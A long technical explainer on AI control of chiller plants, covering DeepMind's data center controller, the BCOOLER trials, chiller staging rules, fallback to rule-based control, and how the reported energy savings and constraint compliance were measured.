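Comparing sensor readings when one chiller is running could help to identify the faulty sensor. If only one of the three chillers' sensors disagrees with the master sensor, that chiller's sensor is probably wrong, but if all three read 2°F higher than the master, the master is more likely to be wrong. A separate, accurately calibrated thermometer would show which sensor is faulty.

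Correcting a sensor can cause a new problem for a day or more. If a chiller sensor has been reading 2°F high and a technician fixes it overnight, BCOOLER's networks still forecast that a setpoint of 47°F will produce a master reading of 45°F, but the water now reaches 47°F. If the technician instead corrects a master sensor that was reading 2°F low, its reading also jumps from 45 to 47°F, but the water temperature hasn't changed. The correction reveals a violation that was already happening.

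Daily retraining would gradually teach the networks the new relationship, but the older data would outweigh the new at first. After a month of control on alternate days, one more day would make up only about 6 percent of BCOOLER's own data. Engineers could speed up the learning by correcting the old log. If a chiller's sensor had read 2°F high, they would subtract 2°F from both the sensor's past readings and the chiller's past setpoints, since the chiller had used that sensor to reach each setpoint. They would need to know when the error began and whether it had grown.

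## Slow decisions and operating modes left to fixed rules

BCOOLER's networks forecast 15 minutes ahead, which is long enough for most settings on a cooling plant. Stopping a chiller commits the plant for much longer, and the order in which the chillers run matters over weeks. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules, not the networks, to decide how many chillers ran, and BCOOLER did not control their order.

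### From five minutes to several weeks

When BCOOLER changes a flow setpoint, the water reaches the new flow within about five minutes, and the old setting soon stops having an effect. If the new flow is wrong, BCOOLER can correct it in the next cycle.

One limit allowed chillers to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. Before stopping one of N chillers, a controller therefore has to predict whether the other N − 1 can supply enough cooling for the next two hours.

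Other limits governed each chiller's share of total use over several weeks. That share depends on the sequence, the order in which chillers start as the load rises. If chiller 1 always starts first, it may run all day while chiller 3 runs only on hot afternoons. The sequence could change only every few weeks. With one change every three weeks, a three-month trial would provide about four examples, far too few to train a network.

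### Why 15 minutes is too short for stopping a chiller

Suppose a plant is running two chillers that can each remove 500 tons of heat. At 9:00 the load is 450 tons and rising by 100 tons an hour, so at 9:15 it will be 475 tons, which one chiller can handle. If BCOOLER stops the other, the water will stay within its limit for the whole forecast, so the filter accepts the action. BCOOLER will probably choose to stop a chiller if running one uses less power than running two at this load.

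The load passes 500 tons at 9:30 and reaches 600 at 10:30. With 1,200 gallons of water flowing per minute, a 600-ton load warms the water by 12°F on each trip through the building, but the remaining chiller can cool it by only 10°F. The water returns to the building about 2°F warmer each time. The two-hour rule forbids restarting the stopped chiller until 11:00, so the controller has to break either that rule or the temperature limit.

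The safety margin wouldn't prevent this, because the 9:00 forecast was correct for the 15 minutes it covered, and all ten networks could have made the same forecast.

A short forecast can also make starting a chiller look wasteful when it would save energy overall. Starting a chiller takes extra energy, and the 15-minute forecast includes all of that extra energy but only an eighth of any savings over the next two hours.

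A two-hour forecast would be harder to learn because it would cover 24 readings instead of three, and the result would depend on 23 later actions instead of two. Luo and colleagues point out that different horizons may also need different sensor inputs. There would also be few examples to learn from. If the number of chillers changed four times a day, 45 days of control would give 180 examples, while BCOOLER could change the flow in any of about 13,000 cycles.

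### Rules above the networks

The team divided BCOOLER into two levels. The upper level read the sensors and chose the number of chillers by rule. It passed that number and the sensor readings to the lower level, which used the networks to choose the other settings. The team based the rules on engineers' knowledge of how many chillers were safe to run and on an analysis of past data.

Luo and colleagues do not give the rules, but *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) describes a common kind. The controller divides the load by the combined capacity of the running chillers. It starts another chiller if the result is above an upper threshold and stops one if the result is below a lower threshold.

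With two 500-ton chillers and thresholds of 0.9 and 0.4, the second chiller starts when the load exceeds 450 tons and stops when it falls below 400. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. If the lower threshold were 0.5, the second chiller would start at 451 tons, the ratio of load to running capacity would drop to 0.45, and the rule would stop the chiller at once.

This rule would have kept both chillers running in the 9:00 example. But if the load had been 390 tons and rising at the same rate, the rule would have stopped one chiller, and the other would have reached full capacity after 66 minutes. To allow for two hours of such growth, the threshold for stopping a chiller would have to be 300 tons. That threshold is unnecessarily cautious on an evening when the load is falling, and running two chillers at a low load can waste energy.

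However, a good rule may not waste much. In Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, a learning program chose the number of chillers and the condenser water temperature for a simulated office building in Brisbane. It learned nearly the same strategy as the usual rules, keeping the condenser water about 4°C above the wet-bulb temperature and starting the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW.

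Over a summer week, the plant used 12,030 kWh with the tuned rule, 11,865 kWh with the learned controller, and 11,871 kWh with an exhaustive search of each hour's options. Choosing both settings better therefore saved only about 1.3 percent. Zhao and colleagues warn that this difference is about as large as their model's error. The learned controller could also change the number of chillers every hour. Still, the result suggests that BCOOLER's team may have given up little in energy savings by using rules for this decision, provided the rules were well tuned.

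### How much of the limit-keeping was learned

| Decision or limit | Time scale | What handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Checked every 5 minutes | Exact checks in the program |
| Limits on sensor readings | Next 15 minutes | Forecasts from the networks |
| Enough chillers for the load | At least 2 hours | Hand-written rules |
| Order in which chillers run | Several weeks | Outside BCOOLER's control |

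The networks handled only the short-term effects of BCOOLER's actions, and even then they depended on the rules. If the rules keep a spare chiller running, the supply water will usually stay within its limit even when the networks' forecasts are poor. The trial's compliance record therefore reflects the combined performance of the rules and the networks.

Mistakes in the rules would affect every candidate action. If the rules chose too few chillers, the lower level could adjust temperatures and flows but could not add a chiller. On a hot afternoon that might not be enough, and control would return to the SOO. If the rules chose too many, BCOOLER would find the most efficient settings for a wasteful number of chillers. The filter wouldn't detect this, because the readings would be within their limits.

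The 2018 data center controller did not choose the number of chillers, so it probably needed no rules of this kind.

### Two ways of cooling with one controller

The plant's operating mode also changed which settings mattered. The compressors run in mechanical cooling but not in free cooling, which can't cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature. If the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, free cooling alone can't meet that limit when the wet-bulb temperature is above 45°F.

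Each mode had its own water temperature setpoints and its own setting for the number of chillers. The limits differed too.

BCOOLER always produced all twelve values, and the plant ignored any that did not apply to its current mode. Luo and colleagues call this masking. In free cooling, for example, the setpoints for mechanical cooling had no effect. Building a separate controller for each mode would have left each one with less data, and the team would still have needed a way to choose between them.

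This was simple, but it could waste part of the search. With four values for each of the three chiller setpoints, there are 64 combinations, all equivalent during free cooling because the plant ignores those setpoints. Unless the program removes the duplicates, it may score the same effective action 64 times. Random thinning could then discard some useful actions while keeping several copies of others.

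Settings that have no effect in some modes also complicate training. Suppose raising a chiller setpoint by one degree saves 10 kW in mechanical cooling and nothing in free cooling. If a network can't distinguish the modes and is trained on equal amounts of data from each, it will learn a saving of 5 kW, which is wrong for both. BCOOLER's networks received the number of chillers in each mode as inputs, so they could learn the difference if the log had enough examples of both. At one site, the published savings cover July 19 to November 1, 2021, a period that probably included little weather cold enough for free cooling.

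Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER could decide when to change modes, but they don't say whether the rules or the networks made that choice. If the rules set the number of running compressors, they would largely have determined the mode too. The two-hour rule would also matter, because switching to free cooling stops every compressor.

### Learning the slow decisions in a simulator

Several members of the team later tried to replace the hand-written upper level with a learned one. Wong and colleagues tested this only in simulation, using a cooling plant model that Chervonyi and colleagues had built.

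That model combines equations for the chillers, towers and pumps with commercial software that simulates the flow of water and heat. Chervonyi and colleagues compared it with data from a large commercial plant in the United States. The model reproduced the main pattern in chiller power, in which running one chiller is more efficient at low loads and running two is more efficient at high loads. They describe their checks as incomplete.

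They also used the model to test three standard learning algorithms on simple tasks. In the hardest task, a program chose how many chillers to run, from zero to three. Choosing zero or three broke a hard limit, which ended the run, and the program received no further reward. Breaking a soft limit could reduce the score without ending the run. Only one algorithm, DMPO, learned the best strategy. Each run lasted ten steps, or 50 simulated minutes, which was too short to test a two-hour commitment.

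Wong and colleagues simulated two chillers under a load that rose and fell, 12 hours at a time. Their design uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an upper learning program makes slow decisions and a lower one makes fast ones. Each time it acts, the upper program can turn chillers on or off, or hand control to the lower program for five minutes to four hours. During that time, the lower program adjusts the chillers' temperature setpoints.

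The score for the whole task was:

score = 30h⁵ − 25m + 4p² − 2c²

Here h measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how evenly the two chillers have shared the running time. The value of m is 1 if the wrong number of chillers is running and 0 otherwise. The value of p is between 0 and 1 and falls as power use rises, and c is how many degrees the temperature is outside a band of 53 to 57°F.

This score lets points earned elsewhere offset violations, an approach BCOOLER's team had avoided. Perfectly even use of the chillers earns 30 points, enough to outweigh a temperature almost 4°F outside the band, while saving energy earns at most 4. These weights help explain why DMPO, trained on the whole score, switched the chillers every five minutes.

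In the hierarchical design, the upper program's score covers even use of the chillers, the number in use and power, while the lower program's score covers power and temperature. Each chiller start uses extra energy, so the upper program's score also discourages frequent switching. After training, the upper program ran each chiller for a few hours at a time.

Wong and colleagues compared this design with the three standard algorithms, a set of fixed rules, and a simpler two-level version whose upper program acted once an hour. The fixed rules held the chillers at 41°F. They started another chiller after the building had been above its upper temperature limit for 10 minutes and stopped one after 15 minutes below its lower limit.

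Over 20 test runs, the hierarchical design used 17 percent less energy than the fixed rules, which broke the temperature limits. The simpler two-level version often broke them too, because it sometimes turned off both chillers to save energy. Of the three standard algorithms, only DMPO learned to alternate the chillers.

The 17 percent figure is a poor guide to what a real plant would save, because the rules could not adjust the water temperature. Zhao and colleagues warn that studies in this field often use weak baselines, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design better rules for a particular plant.

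The experiment also left out the hardest part of BCOOLER's problem, deciding how many chillers to run. Building operators set the correct number in advance, and in these tests it was always one. The upper program had to learn which chiller to run and when to change over, but not whether N − 1 chillers would be enough for a changing load. No fixed rule prevented it from restarting a chiller within two hours. It avoided doing so because of the energy this would use, but that incentive is less reliable than a check that rejects the command.

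Training took about 14 million processor-core hours. In a separate test, Wong and colleagues allowed each program only 28 days of simulated data, and the hierarchical design still gave the best balance of temperature, power and infrequent switching. A real plant could supply that much data in a month, but the program would make its early mistakes on real chillers.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a different design for an Australian university. A learning program chooses the flow through each chiller and so determines which ones run. Its inputs include a forecast of the building's load, which helps it look further ahead. The limits are ranked, and when several are broken, only the highest-ranked of those affects the score. The limit on frequent switching is also soft here, so the program can switch chillers often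 if the score is high enough.

### Chiller staging on real plants

Staging is the choice of how many chillers to run and which ones. The clearest sign that learned control of staging has reached working plants comes from Phaidra, which sells such systems. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* traces the company's origins to Jim Gao's work on Google's data centers.

Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes a drug manufacturing site in Pennsylvania with four connected chiller plants. In a month-long trial at one plant in spring 2021, staff reviewed the software's recommendations and carried them out by hand. Phaidra reports that unnecessary equipment running time fell by 50.9 percent. The software was ready to control all four plants directly by April 2022. Early in 2023, the company added another program to divide the cooling load among the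 plants.

The drop in running time suggests that the recommendations covered which machines should run. Phaidra's *Prepare your DE Systems for AI Integration* (2023) also lists the number of chillers among the settings the company's software can control, and chiller starts and stops among the limits. But the company does not say whether a learned model or a rule chose the number of chillers at Merck, or how the software limited restarts. By 2026, Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token production across your AI factory infrastructure* was advertising a "Chiller Staging Agent" that prepares for sudden rises in a data center's power use, but it gave no separate trial results for the agent.

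In Trane's current product, the conventional control system manages the rotation, staging and sequencing of chillers, according to Trane's *Chiller plant control* (2026). An optional AI service can adjust that system's setpoints and decisions, but Trane doesn't specify whether those include how many chillers run. None of these company accounts documents a learned model that chose how many chillers to run on a working plant while keeping to a fixed minimum time between starts.

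## On-site checks, monitoring and return to rule-based control

Actions from DeepMind's software had to pass through the on-site control system before reaching a pump or chiller. That system could reject an action or return the plant to rule-based control. This protection mattered most when the networks' forecasts were wrong, because the software's own filter for sensor readings relied on those forecasts.

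### The eight mechanisms of 2018

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the data center controller and give most of them a single line:

| Mechanism | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Actions whose effects the networks can't forecast reliably |
| Two-layer verification | Unsafe actions that one set of checks misses |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A plant running on old settings after the connection fails |
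| Continuous monitoring | Broken limits after an action has passed every check |
| Automatic failover to a "neutral state" | Learned control continuing after it has broken a limit |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden changes in the plant during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant with no controller once learned control stops |
| Human override | Problems that the automatic checks don't recognize |

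In two-layer verification, the cloud software first checks its chosen action against a list of constraints that the operators defined. The local control system then checks the instructions it receives against its own list. The second check helps if the cloud software has a bug or an outdated limit, or if an instruction arrives garbled, but not if both lists contain the same mistake. Gamble and Gao call the second check "redundant", which suggests that the lists overlapped, but they don't say whether different people wrote them.

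They also don't define the "neutral state". It could be a set of fixed safe settings, the settings from before the violation, or the backup rules themselves. The difference matters if the load is rising, because only the backup rules would respond to it.

The operators' commands took priority over the AI's. According to the news report *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), a manager could watch the system, see its confidence in the changes it proposed, and intervene. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centers, told the reporter that managers trusted the earlier advisory system and had few concerns about giving the new one more control.

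The hard part for operators may have been knowing when to intervene. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) mentions a data center in the American Midwest where the AI changed the cooling plant's settings during a tornado watch. The changes seemed counterintuitive to the operators but proved, on closer scrutiny, to save energy in those conditions. Dan Fuenffinger, the operator whom Gamble and Gao quote, was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. Overriding every surprising setting would have lost savings like these, but an operator who has often seen strange settings turn out well may hesitate to override a dangerous one.

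### How a local controller can judge the settings it receives

The application by Gao and colleagues became a US patent in November 2023. Its main claim covers a control system that adopts one set of proposed settings, then later rejects another set that would cause "unstable conditions" and uses default settings instead. The patent describes several of the jobs on the 2018 list in more detail but doesn't identify any data center that used the design.

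Gao and colleagues describe an on-site controller that receives proposed settings and the plant's current sensor readings. It can also receive a heartbeat, a signal that confirms the connection to the machine learning system is working.

The controller can first check whether machine learning mode is on. An operator can turn this mode off by hand, and the machine learning system can turn it off through a setting. The controller uses its default rules when the mode is off or when equipment in the facility has failed. It may also use them if it loses contact with other controllers or equipment.

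If the mode is on, the controller can compare each proposed setting with its allowed range. In the patent's example of ten cooling towers, one value over its limit is enough to reject the whole proposal. But checking settings one at a time can miss a bad combination. For example, a proposal to run three chillers with one condenser water pump may pass because each number is within its range, even if three chillers need three pumps.

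Another test compares recent proposals. If their variance or rate of change exceeds a threshold, the controller treats the predictions as unstable. For example, tower setpoints of 68, 75, 67 and 76°F may all be within range, but they jump by 7 to 9 degrees each time. Their variance is about 16, compared with about 1 for 68, 69, 70 and 71°F. A network that proposes the same bad setting every time would pass this test. The patent mentions that predictions can also be "simply incorrect" but gives no method for detecting this.

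The controller can also check the state of the plant. If the temperature at some point in the facility is above a threshold, the controller rejects machine learning control regardless of the proposed settings.

After a failed check, the controller may hold the plant at its "last known good" settings before switching to the default rules. This prevents an abrupt change at first, but the patent doesn't define "good" or specify how long the hold lasts. Settings that worked at 2:00 may provide too little cooling at 2:30 if the load has risen. The patent also doesn't explain how the plant moves from the held settings to the ones set by the rules, which may be very different.

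If the controller receives no signal within a set time limit, the default rules take over. For example, if the limit is 10 minutes and the last signal came at 2:00, they take over just after 2:10. The plant presumably keeps its last settings until then. A shorter limit reduces this delay but causes unnecessary handovers when a message is late. The heartbeat could allow a limit of less than five minutes, the interval between actions in the 2018 system.

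After a timeout, the controller may also turn machine learning mode off. The plant would then stay on its default rules even after the connection returned. The patent doesn't specify who or what would turn the mode on again.

### How BCOOLER gained and lost control

At the commercial sites, the sequence of operations (SOO) controlled the plant by default. According to Luo and colleagues, BCOOLER began sending recommendations when it was ready, but the building management system (BMS) accepted them only after its operator flipped a switch. This let people examine the recommendations before any took effect.

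Once BCOOLER was in control, the BMS still checked each action and could alter it. The patent's controller is less flexible because it accepts or refuses each proposal as a whole. The BMS could correct a single value and keep BCOOLER in control, but the plant then carried out a combination of values that the networks had not chosen.

Control could return to the SOO automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Either DeepMind or Trane could also turn BCOOLER off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Luo and colleagues don't publish the tolerances or describe individual reversions in detail, so the times and readings in the following cases are invented.

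### A violation beyond the tolerance

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, with a tolerance of 1 degree:

| Time | Supply water | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 44.6°F | BCOOLER's action passes the filter and the BMS carries it out |
| 14:02 | – | A fault reduces one chiller's output |
| 14:05 | 46.2°F | The reading exceeds the tolerance and the SOO takes over |
| 14:10 | 46.8°F | The SOO has started another chiller, but warm water is still returning from the building |
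| 14:35 | 45.0°F | The water is back within its limit |

The automatic handover works as intended, but the water is too warm for about half an hour. The forecast at 14:00 could not have included the fault, and the monitor reacts only when a reading is already too high.

Engineers could get an earlier response by setting the trigger below the temperature that causes harm. If the rooms stay comfortable up to 47°F, a handover at 46°F leaves some margin. But a lower trigger also stops BCOOLER for harmless readings near the limit, where it often saves the most energy.

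A smaller violation could also end BCOOLER's control. At 45.4°F the water is still within the tolerance, but the filter requires the highest of the next three readings to be at or below 45°F, with an extra margin for uncertainty. If no action can cool the water enough in five minutes, the filter removes every candidate and control returns to the SOO. Luo and colleagues' published algorithm has no exception for a reading already over its limit, but they mention further manual adjustments to the handling of constraints, which may have dealt with this.

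### A cycle with no action

At 9:00 on another day, the supply water is at 44.2°F and every reading is within its limit. BCOOLER lists candidate settings and forecasts their effects, but by 9:01 its filters have removed them all. It hands control to the SOO, which chooses the next settings. That afternoon, engineers trace the failure to a conflict between two limits and work with Trane to correct it.

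This reversion happens before any reading is too high, so the SOO takes over a plant in better condition than in the previous case. It depends on the BMS detecting that there is no action. The program can report an empty list if it has finished its search, but it may send nothing if it has crashed, and the BMS would then need a time limit like the one in the patent. Luo and colleagues don't describe how the BMS detected such a failure.

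### An objection from one of the companies

At 10:00, BCOOLER sets the condenser water colder than the SOO ever has. A Trane engineer notices at 10:08 and turns BCOOLER off at 10:12. By then it has sent two more actions, at 10:05 and 10:10. The SOO runs the plant while engineers check whether water that cold could harm a chiller. They conclude that it could not, and at 15:00 Trane flips the switch to let BCOOLER resume.

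Luo and colleagues state that Trane had to flip the switch again after someone turned BCOOLER off by hand. They do not make clear whether Trane also had to do so after an automatic return to rule-based control.

A manual restart would be useful there too. Without one, BCOOLER could let the water get too warm, hand over to the SOO until it cooled, and then take control again and repeat the mistake. But if BCOOLER stops at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and no one restarts it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the SOO runs the plant for 54 hours. The building loses some energy savings during that time but still has the control system it had before the trial.

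### Heat left in the plant at the handover

When the SOO takes over from BCOOLER, it starts from whatever temperatures BCOOLER left. Suppose the chilled water loop holds 20,000 gallons and is 2°F too warm. The plant must remove about 28 ton-hours of heat to correct this, on top of the heat that the building keeps adding. With 100 tons of spare capacity, this takes about 17 minutes, but with 20 tons it takes more than 80 minutes. Full recovery takes longer because the building's air, walls and furniture also hold extra heat.

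When Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers, they left out the first two hours of data after each handover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. This makes the comparison fairer but removes the period in which a difficult handover would be easiest to see.

The SOO also takes over the equipment in whatever state BCOOLER left it. If BCOOLER's rules stopped a chiller at 13:30, that chiller may be unavailable at 14:05. BCOOLER was limited to one start and stop every two hours, but the paper doesn't specify whether the SOO was too. If the chiller's own controls enforce a similar delay, the SOO has to operate without that chiller.

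Smooth transfer can slow recovery. If BCOOLER has set the chilled water to 48°F and the SOO's setpoint is 44°F, the transfer takes 40 minutes at half a degree every five minutes. That pace is sensible when an engineer turns BCOOLER off as a precaution. When the water is already too warm, a faster change may be worth some extra strain on the equipment. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the 2018 system distinguished between these situations.

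### Checks that share a sensor

A second check adds little protection if it relies on the same faulty information as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses one unsafe action in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one unsafe action in 10,000 gets past both. If half of each check's misses come from a faulty sensor that they both use, about one in 200 does.

When the master sensor reads 2°F low, as in the earlier example, BCOOLER's filter and the monitor both miss the violation. A BMS check would miss it too if it used the same sensor. The BMS may have used other sensors, but Luo and colleagues don't list its checks.

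Limits on commands don't depend on a temperature sensor, but they catch the problem only if they are narrow enough. At one site, BCOOLER could set a chiller as high as 52°F, so the 47°F setpoint in that example would be within the limit. Complaints from people in warm rooms might reveal the error, but only after it had affected them.

### When the rules break the limits too

Returning to the SOO helps only if the SOO handles the situation better than BCOOLER, and it sometimes broke the same observation constraints that BCOOLER did. Luo and colleagues don't describe another automatic fallback for those cases.

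Handing control from BCOOLER to the SOO could even cause a violation of the operating limits. Suppose a chiller's sensor reads 2°F lower than the master sensor, which is correct. BCOOLER can learn to set that chiller to 43°F so that the supply water reaches 45°F. If the SOO always uses a setpoint of 45°F, the water warms to 47°F after the handover.

The SOO is also a good fallback because it runs on site, needs no forecasts from neural networks, and is familiar to the operators. It therefore protects well against a software bug or a bad recommendation, and a rule-based system in a data center can also take over when the cloud connection fails. The SOO helps less when the problem is a broken chiller, extreme weather or a faulty sensor that it also uses.

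### Altered commands and the training log

When the BMS alters an action, it can also affect what BCOOLER learns. Luo and colleagues treat the BMS as part of the environment, along with the chiller plant and the weather, so the networks can learn about an alteration if it is consistent. For example, if the BMS always raises chiller setpoints below 42°F to 42°F, the logged results are the same for 41°F and 42°F, and the networks can correctly learn that requesting 41°F has the same effect as requesting 42°F.

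An alteration causes trouble when it depends on something the networks don't receive as an input. Suppose BCOOLER often requests one condenser water pump, but the BMS sometimes keeps two running to protect a chiller. If the log records only the request, some examples will show "one pump" using as much power as two. With enough of these examples, the networks may learn that the number of pumps hardly affects power use. They had already made this mistake when trained on the SOO's data, for a different reason.

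Recording what the equipment actually did would correct the forecasts, but BCOOLER could keep requesting one pump because the forecast saving is real, even though the BMS rejects the request each time. If the log held both the request and the final command, engineers could find and count these mismatches. Luo and colleagues don't say which of the two their log contained.

The patent's design avoids this problem because the controller either adopts a proposal unchanged or rejects it. But one bad value returns the whole plant to its default rules, even if the other settings are fine.

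### How often control returned to the rules

Neither Gamble and Gao nor Luo and colleagues report how often control returned to the rules or how long it stayed there. Luo and colleagues write only that "some" cycles produced no action, and they mention an unexplained pause in one of the trials in August. They also don't report how often the BMS altered an action.

Without these counts, it is hard to tell how much of the safe operation came from learned control rather than its backup. A controller might revert only twice in three months and handle nearly every situation itself, or it might revert every hot afternoon and leave the hardest conditions to the SOO, which would make its own record look better.

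For example, suppose the supply water stays above its limit plus the tolerance for 20 readings in a row on a day when BCOOLER is in charge. If control returns to the SOO after the first reading, one violation occurs under BCOOLER and the other 19 under the SOO. Leaving out the two hours after the handover would remove those 19 from both controllers' records. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they treated unplanned reversions like the scheduled daily handovers.

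## Measured results: energy saved and limits kept

The 2018 data center controller improved cooling efficiency by about 30 percent, according to Gamble and Gao, while Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of 9 and 13 percent at BCOOLER's two sites. The BCOOLER figures are better supported, because BCOOLER and the sequence of operations (SOO) ran the same plants during the same months. For both systems, there is much less data on staying within limits than on saving energy.

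### The 2018 figure and its historical baseline

Gamble and Gao measured the improvement in kW per ton. It was 12 percent when autonomous control began and about 30 percent nine months later. For example, a plant that had used 0.50 kW per ton would have used 0.44 at first and 0.35 after nine months.

Both percentages compare the data centers with their own records from before AI control. But kW per ton also changes with the weather, the server load and the condition of the equipment, so a cool spring or new fans could improve it without any change in control. Running the old rules on some days, or at similar data centers, would have helped separate these effects from the effect of AI control, but Gamble and Gao don't describe any such comparison or any correction for weather or load.

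The baseline is also unclear. Before 2018, Google's operators carried out the earlier software's recommendations by hand. If the baseline covers that period, the 30 percent is on top of what those recommendations saved, but if it is earlier, the 30 percent includes those savings. The 40 percent cut in cooling energy that Evans and Gao reported in 2016 came from the advisory software, so it can't be added to the later figure. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticized the 2016 claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The 2018 figure has the same weakness, since it comes from a company post with no accompanying technical paper.

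A graph in the post shows the improvement from September 2017 to July 2018 as "trailing twelve-month" performance, although the controller had been running for less than a year. If each point averages only the months since launch, the improvement in the latest months must have been much higher than 30 percent. For example, if that average rose steadily from 12 to 29 percent, the improvement at the end would have been about 46 percent. If the average also includes months before launch, part of the rise may come from those months dropping out of the average.

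Gamble and Gao attribute the rise in savings to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period. They don't say what counts as an example. One plant sampled every five minutes yields about 105,000 snapshots a year, so if each snapshot were one example, the data would have had to come from hundreds of plants. The seasons also changed during those months, and engineers may have improved the software, so the graph is weak evidence that the additional data caused the rise in savings.

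On safety, Gamble and Gao write only that the system was operating "safely and dependably". They don't report how many times limits were broken or how many times the system returned to rule-based control.

### Two controllers on alternate days

BCOOLER's trials did have a concurrent comparison, with BCOOLER and the SOO alternating daily for three months at each site. Both controllers therefore ran in similar weather. They also ran on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends, because a week has an odd number of days and the controller that ran on Monday one week did not run on Monday the next.

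Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours of data after each handover to limit the effect of heat left over from the previous controller's turn. This kept 22 hours of data from each day. Shorter turns would have meant dropping more data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a trial in which the ride-hailing company DiDi alternated two dispatch programs every three hours. On that schedule, a two-hour gap would have removed two thirds of BCOOLER's data. Two hours may still be too short if the building holds heat for longer.

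The team also sorted the hours into bands of similar outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant spent in it. Matching the load meant that BCOOLER couldn't appear more efficient simply by delivering less cooling.

How the team did the averaging can affect the result, as these invented figures show:

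| Conditions | Hours | SOO power | BCOOLER power | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, low load | 500 | 200 kW | 160 kW | 20% |
| Hot weather, high load | 500 | 800 kW | 760 kW | 5% |

Weighting the two percentages by time gives a saving of 12.5 percent, but the plant uses only 8 percent less energy over the whole period because it uses most of its energy in the hot hours. Luo and colleagues report each band's result as a percentage but don't say whether they averaged percentages or amounts of energy. BCOOLER saved proportionally more in mild conditions, so an average of percentages would probably overstate the share of energy it saved.

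The figures also cover only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water can save energy there but make the building's air-handling fans use more energy to cool the rooms, and the figures would not include that increase.

### What BCOOLER saved, and when

Luo and colleagues report savings of approximately 9 and 13 percent "respectively" at their two sites. Rawat assigns 9 percent to the university and 13 percent to the mixed-use building because they introduce the sites in that order. The text gives no margin of error for either figure. The difference between the sites could be partly chance, because each controller ran for only about 45 days per site and the hours within a day are not independent.

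BCOOLER's energy savings over the SOO were largest in cooler weather and at low loads, but it still used less energy than the SOO when outdoor temperature and load were high. Luo and colleagues suggest that the savings shrank in those conditions because equipment close to its maximum capacity leaves few choices. If every chiller and tower has to run hard, changing the balance between them saves little.

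The plant is also most likely to break a temperature limit in these conditions. A manager who mainly wants to keep the building cool on the hottest days would therefore take on the new controller's risks when its benefits are smallest.

Luo and colleagues say the BCOOLER trials took place in the "shoulder season", between warmer and cooler weather, and argue that this variety of conditions makes it more likely that the controller would work all year. But the savings over a full year could be lower if the summer is long and hot, and the trials provide little evidence of how BCOOLER would perform in a cold winter.

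Savings at one site also grew during the trial. The plotted savings are cumulative, so savings in the later weeks must have been higher than the final figure. Luo and colleagues offer three possible explanations: BCOOLER had learned from more data, the team had fixed software problems, and the fall weather left more room for improvement. We can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Other factors may likewise have contributed to the 2018 rise in savings from 12 to 30 percent, which Gamble and Gao attribute to data alone.

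### How good the rules were

Before the trials, the project team inspected and adjusted the plants to make them "AI ready", which included tuning the SOO. Luo and colleagues conclude that BCOOLER would probably save more at an average plant, where nobody has recently tuned the rules. This is plausible, but tuning the rules would produce some of that larger saving without a learned controller.

The tuned rules still held the condenser water setpoint constant. Rules that adjusted it to the weather might have achieved some of BCOOLER's saving. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a tuned rule of that kind did almost as well as a learned controller. The trial would have been more useful with a third group of days run under such rules.

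BCOOLER's savings are unsurprising for this field. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* reports that early learned controllers cut cooling costs by low double-digit percentages compared with manually configured systems. It also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

### How often the readings met their limits

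In their introduction, Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER saved energy "while satisfying system constraints". The program could guarantee this for the action constraints, but in their more detailed account, they write that it satisfied the observation constraints "most of the time at a comparable rate to the SOO". Both controllers sometimes broke them.

The phrase could mean that BCOOLER met each limit most of the time, or that it matched the SOO on most limits and did worse on a few. The difference would matter if one of those few limits protected a chiller.

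The published evidence for the claim of comparable compliance is a chart of how well the controllers satisfied each observation constraint, averaged over the trial at one of the two buildings. Neither the text nor the caption gives a percentage for any constraint, and there is no equivalent chart for the other building.

An average rate also doesn't measure how serious the violations were. At one reading every five minutes, 45 days of control produce about 13,000 readings per sensor. If 2 percent are over the limit, that is about 260 readings, or nearly 22 hours. The sensor could have been a tenth of a degree too warm at scattered moments, or 5 degrees too warm for most of a day. Luo and colleagues don't report how far readings went over their limits or how long they stayed there.

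The timing of violations could also matter. Two controllers with the same average compliance might break their limits in different conditions, such as on quiet nights or on hot afternoons when the building is full. The energy results are broken down by temperature and load, but the compliance results are not.

It is unclear whether the compliance chart includes the two hours after each handover, when a sudden change of setpoints could itself push a reading over its limit. The team also relaxed some limits that were too tight during the project, and Luo and colleagues don't say whether the chart compares early readings with the original limits or the revised ones.

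They also write that BCOOLER maintained the same level of comfort for occupants. They base this on the managers' limits and report no survey or complaint records. The inference is reasonable if the limits describe what occupants need, but the team had found it hard to write limits that did.

Matching the SOO is still meaningful, because the SOO's record shows what violations the building already had, and no controller can keep every reading within a badly chosen limit. Three months is probably long enough to reveal a large difference between the controllers in frequent, minor violations.

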